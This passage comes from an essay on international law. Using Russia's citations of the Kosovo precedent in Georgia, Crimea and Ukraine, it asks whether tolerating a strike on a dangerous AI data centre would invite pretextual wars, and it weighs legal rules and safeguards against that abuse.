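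Putin left out a qualification from the same paragraph as one of the sentences he quoted. The ICJ explained there that the Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations of independence because they were connected with an unlawful use of force. Crimea's leaders declared independence after armed men had seized its parliament. Putin said in the speech that Russian forces had not entered Crimea but were already there under an agreement with Ukraine. A month later he admitted that Russian servicemen had backed the local forces.

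He raised the 1999 bombing separately, as evidence that Western states ignore the Security Council when it does not give them what they want. He did not claim that NATO's war gave Russia a right to use force, and he denied that Russia had intervened at all.

On 24 February 2022 Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in a speech that put the bombing of Belgrade first in a list of Western breaches of international law. His stated legal grounds were self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and Russia's new treaties with Donetsk and Luhansk, the breakaway Ukrainian regions it had recognized three days earlier. He also claimed to be protecting people there from genocide. In March the ICJ said it had seen no evidence to support that claim and ordered Russia to suspend the invasion. In April Putin told the UN secretary-general that the ICJ's opinion on Kosovo had entitled the two regions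 to declare independence without Ukraine's permission.

| | Stated ground for force | Use of the 1999 bombing | Use of the 2008 independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2008 | Defence of peacekeepers and citizens; stopping genocide | None in Medvedev's statement | A "special case" to match Russia's recognition of two regions |
| Crimea, 2014 | Denied using force | Evidence of Western hypocrisy | Legal precedent for secession |
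| Ukraine, 2022 | Self-defence; stopping genocide | Evidence of Western hypocrisy | Legal precedent for secession |

No Russian president said in these speeches that Russia had broken the law for good reasons. Russia always claimed to be acting legally, so it did not rely on the verdict "illegal but legitimate". It used the 1999 bombing to accuse others of hypocrisy, and it could have done so just as well if the Kosovo Commission had condemned the war, because NATO's members bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's permission and went unpunished.

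Russia based its legal argument on Kosovo's independence, which has no counterpart in the AI case because a coalition that bombs a data centre and leaves has not created a new state. The Russian cases therefore support the abuse objection to an AI strike less than they may seem to. But Russia's false claims of genocide in 2008 and 2022 show that a government can make the humanitarian argument in bad faith.

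### Would Russia have acted anyway?

Russia's reasons for fighting did not depend on Kosovo. According to IIFFMCG, Russia had been handing out its passports in South Ossetia and Abkhazia on a massive scale, which let it claim later that it was protecting its citizens. In his Crimea speech, Putin complained about NATO's expansion, missile defence and threats to Russia's position in Ukraine, and he compared Russia to a spring that snaps back when compressed too far. Crimea was also home to Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russian troops had intervened in conflicts in Georgia and Moldova in the 1990s, before NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo.

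Governments have also invented humanitarian reasons for war without any help from Kosovo. Hitler claimed in 1938 to be protecting ethnic Germans in Czechoslovakia.

Russia's stated principles changed with its interests. In March 1999 its ambassador to the UN, Sergey Lavrov, told the Security Council that no consideration can justify aggression. Lavrov became foreign minister in 2004 and has held the post through all three Russian cases. *Russian strategic narratives on R2P in the near abroad* finds that Russia stressed sovereignty in the case of Kosovo, where doing so helped Serbia, but used the language of the responsibility to protect in Georgia, where it stood to gain influence.

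Kosovo probably affected Russia's decision to recognize the Georgian regions. *Georgia: Russia formally recognizes separatist regions*, a news report from the time, noted that the regions had long sought recognition but that Moscow had only recently become inclined to grant it. Western states recognized Kosovo in February, and Russia recognized the regions in August, after the war. The war was the more immediate cause, but Churkin himself said that Kosovo had given an extra push to everyone working for independence.

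The objection's second premise requires only that the precedent makes abuse easier, not that the precedent is the sole cause. Citing Kosovo did not win Russia much open support. Bush (2008) condemned Medvedev's recognition of the regions the same day, in *Statement on the Situation in Georgia*. Only a handful of UN members followed Russia's example. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members backed a resolution declaring the Crimea referendum invalid, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly then voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognize any change in Crimea's status.

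The precedent may have helped Russia get those 58 abstentions. A government that depends on Russian weapons or distrusts the West can justify abstaining by saying that both sides break the rules. But it might have abstained anyway, and nobody can separate the effect of Kosovo from the effect of Iraq in 2003. The Russian record shows at most that the precedent made some wars a little easier to defend, and there is little evidence that it caused any.

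### Could a false justification restrain the state that uses it?

Ryan Goodman, a law professor then at Harvard, argued against this objection in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006), saying that humanitarian justifications can restrain even governments that use them in bad faith. Leaders who present a war as a rescue create expectations among their own citizens, which may make it harder for them to annex territory, bomb the people they claim to be saving, or refuse a settlement that would protect those people.

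Russia's conduct offers mixed support for Goodman's mechanism. In 2008 its forces advanced well beyond South Ossetia but withdrew from most of those positions by early October, although French mediation may explain the withdrawal better than Russia's promise to protect civilians. In 2022 the humanitarian claim did not visibly restrain Russia. Its troops headed for Kyiv on the first day, hundreds of kilometres from the people Putin said he was protecting, and in September Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. The mechanism works best where voters, courts and newspapers can hold leaders to what they said, and few of them could do so in Russia by 2022.

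Goodman was defending a legal right of humanitarian intervention, not the Commission's halfway position. If he is right, a clear legal rule would restrain governments better than vague tolerance, because critics would know exactly what a government has to show.

The Commission answered the objection differently, arguing that the greater danger was too little intervention, because governments rarely want to risk their soldiers to stop massacres abroad. This was a reasonable view of the 1990s, after Rwanda and Srebrenica. But governments that are reluctant to rescue foreigners may still be eager to invade their neighbours. A rule that encouraged rescuers a little and aggressors a lot would make things worse, even if there were too few rescues to begin with.

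False humanitarian claims also make real rescues harder. In *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), a debate published by the Carnegie Council, Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, complained that attempts to justify the Iraq war as a humanitarian intervention had given intervention a bad name.

### How many pretexts cancel one rescue?

Whether the precedent does more harm than good depends on how many pretextual wars it causes and how deadly they are. Suppose a justified war saves 10,000 more lives than it takes. If the precedent causes one extra pretextual war that kills 10,000 people, that war cancels the gain. IIFFMCG put the deaths in the Georgian war at about 850, so it would take about twelve wars of that size to do the same. A war on the scale of Ukraine, taken here as 500,000 deaths, would cancel the gain fifty times over.

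A precedent only makes a government that was already considering war slightly more likely to start one. The expected deaths from each such occasion are the deaths in a typical pretextual war multiplied by the increase in the chance of war. Dividing the lives saved by that figure gives the number of occasions that would cancel the gain.

| Deaths in each pretextual war | Rise in the chance of war on each occasion | Occasions that cancel 10,000 lives saved |
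|---|---|---|
| 850 | 5 percentage points | 235 |
| 10,000 | 5 percentage points | 20 |
| 500,000 | 1 percentage point | 2 |
| 500,000 | 5 percentage points | fewer than 1 |

Except for the deaths in Georgia, the inputs are invented. The result depends mostly on the largest wars, because one occasion for a war like the one in Ukraine outweighs hundreds of occasions for a war like the one in Georgia. The strength of the objection therefore depends more on whether the precedent makes an invasion by a great power even slightly more likely than on how many governments cite it.

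The precedent may also encourage rescues. If such a precedent had raised the chance of stopping half the killing in Rwanda by 5 percentage points, it would have saved an expected 20,000 lives, twice the gain from the original war. The arithmetic therefore can't establish whether tolerating the Kosovo war was a mistake.

### Three possible rules

States could respond to unauthorized wars in at least three ways. Under an absolute ban, they would treat every such war as illegal and impose the full consequences on the state that fought it, whatever its motives. Under a ban with excused breaches, the war would still be illegal, but other states could reduce the consequences if the case for it was strong enough. Under a codified exception, a war would be lawful if it met conditions listed in a treaty or a General Assembly resolution.

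| Rule | What a government with a pretext can say | What happens to a real rescue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | "Others broke the ban too" | Rescuers pay in full or stay at home | Nobody punishes powerful states |
| Ban with excused breaches | "Excuse us as you excused NATO" | Rescuers admit the breach and ask for leniency | No agreed judge of excuses |
| Codified exception | "We meet the conditions" | Lawful if it meets the conditions | States judge their own case |

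In theory, an absolute ban leaves the least room for pretexts. In practice, the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any penalty against themselves, so the ban would deter mainly weaker states. It would also require governments to treat rescuing a population the same as conquering one. Most would not, and with each exception they would return to tacitly excusing breaches.

A codified exception would at least let outsiders check a claim against a published list. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and how to prevent them, made a similar check of Russia's war in Georgia, using tests drawn from the responsibility to protect. It found the evidence of atrocities too weak to justify force and doubted that protecting civilians was Russia's main purpose. But governments would have to agree on the list first. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos quote Michael Byers and Simon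 Chesterman, who thought it "extremely unlikely" that workable criteria would ever satisfy more than "a handful of states". Russia would also have claimed to meet the conditions, and its veto would have kept the Council from deciding otherwise.

An excuse for illegal force is harder to abuse if a government must admit the breach before asking to be excused. A government that wants to look innocent will not do that, and Russia claimed to be acting legally in all three cases. Putin could not have cited such a rule without first telling Russians that their army was breaking international law. NATO's members never admitted a breach either, so Kosovo would not qualify as it stands. Admission can become an empty gesture, so the rule must also impose consequences such as compensation and a court hearing. This version looks like the best of the three, mainly because the other two depend on a judge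 that the UN doesn't have.

### When the coalition's leader has its own AI laboratory

In the test case so far, the coalition has no obvious reason to want the host's data centre destroyed except the danger it poses. Suppose that the coalition's leading member is home to one of the world's top AI companies. That company trains its systems just below the treaty's limit and competes for customers with the company using the host's data centre. This variation is also invented, but any coalition that included the United States or China would resemble it.

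Suppose investors value the leader's company at $1 trillion and the strike raises that value by 1% because a rival has lost its main site. The company's owners gain $10 billion. The 200,000 chips in the data centre cost about $5 billion, and the leader's share of the compensation would be $200 million. Even if the leader paid for every chip, its company's owners would gain twice what the strike cost the taxpayers.

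Under the Commission's tenth principle, intervening states may not *seek* territory or economic gain. The leader could answer that it wanted only to remove the danger and that its company's profit was a side effect. Nobody could prove otherwise, because the same strike would serve both aims. The older Danish criterion of "disinterestedness" is harder to satisfy, since the leader has an interest whether or not that interest motivated the strike.

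Intention matters more in humanitarian intervention than in most areas of law. Jeangène Vilmer, in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, notes that every definition of the term refers to its goal, so the concept depends on the intervening state having the right intention. In his *Ethique et politique de l'intervention humanitaire armée* (2008), he adds that other scholars mocked the demand for absolute disinterestedness as naive, although many self-described realists quietly assume it.

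No coalition could be completely disinterested in stopping an AI project that could kill everyone, because its own citizens would be among the dead. A more useful test is whether the coalition would be as happy with a peaceful solution. A government that feared only the danger would be satisfied if the host admitted inspectors, stopped the dangerous run and kept its data centre for other work. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor would not be, and it would be tempted to make offers that the host was sure to refuse. Outsiders can examine the terms a coalition offers for evidence of its motives.

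IIFFMCG applied a simpler rule to Russia, holding that a neighbour with important political interests in a region could not claim to be intervening there on humanitarian grounds. By analogy, a state with a leading AI laboratory could not lead a strike on a competitor's laboratory. This would rule out the most suspicious cases, but also the states best placed to recognize and destroy a dangerous project. Smaller states could make the decision instead, but they might still depend on American or Chinese intelligence, and whoever supplied it would choose what to leave out.

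### Is "dangerous AI" easier to allege than mass killing?

A government that falsely alleges a massacre risks being found out, because mass killing leaves graves, refugees and witnesses. Russia's claim of 2,000 dead in South Ossetia fell to 162 within months. A false claim about a dangerous AI system is much safer to make, because there are no victims yet, the strike will damage the building that holds the evidence, and the absence of a disaster afterward would not disprove the claim.

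A precedent for attacking AI projects would also apply to more countries than one for stopping atrocities. Few governments commit mass atrocities at any one time, but many countries have or want large data centres, and for almost any advanced project, a government could find an expert who considers it dangerous. A state that meant to attack its neighbour for other reasons could add a data centre to its list of targets and call the whole war a safety measure. Putin made a similar allegation about a future weapon in February 2022, when he accused Ukraine of seeking nuclear arms.

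In some ways, an AI pretext would be less convincing than a humanitarian one. Large training runs need chips and electricity that outsiders can estimate, so a government could not plausibly accuse a country with only a few thousand ordinary servers of running one. Only a few states could credibly claim to understand the danger, and after the Iraq War many people would distrust them.

The arithmetic is also different in the AI case. In the earlier calculation, a strike on a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone prevented 24 million expected deaths. Suppose the precedent raises the chance of a war like Ukraine by 1 percentage point each time someone has an opportunity to abuse it. Each opportunity then adds 5,000 expected deaths, and 4,800 opportunities would cancel the benefit. But if states with nuclear weapons began to cite the precedent against one another's AI projects, a war might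 kill 500 million people. A 1-point rise in the chance of that war adds 5 million expected deaths, so five such opportunities would cancel the benefit. On these figures, the most serious abuse would be a nuclear power treating its rival's leading laboratory as a legitimate target.

### Four safeguards and their weaknesses

A coalition could publish its evidence before attacking, so that the host government, other governments and independent researchers could challenge it. That would expose a crude pretext. But the best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, which governments will not reveal, and detailed evidence can still be wrong, as it was over Iraq. Publishing early also gives the developers time to copy their model and move it. The coalition could instead show the evidence to a small panel of outsiders sworn to secrecy, but then the public would have to trust the panel.

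Inspectors who answer to neither side could check how many chips a site has, how much power it uses and perhaps what it is training. They would protect the host against a false accusation and the coalition against its own mistakes. However, the host can refuse them, and inspectors who are both expert and neutral would be hard to find, because many of the people who understand advanced AI systems work or have worked for the companies that build them.

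**Equal limits on the coalition's own projects.** The coalition's leader would gain much less from a strike if its own laboratory had to stop whatever the coalition bombed others for doing. Equal limits would also make Goodman's mechanism work, because voters and rival politicians at home could ask why their own company was still training. But a company that already has powerful systems keeps its lead when everyone stops, and a leader could accept a limit because it was ahead. The leader could also resume training once the host's chips were gone. To guard against that, the coalition would have to let inspectors into its own laboratories before the strike and keep them there for years afterwards.

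**Compensation.** A promise to pay for mistakes would make a government think harder before attacking. But it may never be possible to show that the coalition was wrong, so the coalition should pay in any case and deposit the money with a neutral body before it attacks. If the state leading the coalition has a competing laboratory, the payment would also have to include what that laboratory gained, or the state could still profit from the strike. Economists could estimate that gain only roughly, since a company's value changes for many reasons.

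A government acting in bad faith can also stage the safeguards. Putin said in 2014 that Crimea had voted in full compliance with democratic procedures, with turnout above 82% and over 96% in favour of joining Russia. Russian troops controlled the peninsula during the vote, and the Ukrainian government had no part in it. A coalition could similarly stage an inspection if it chose the inspectors and decided when they left.
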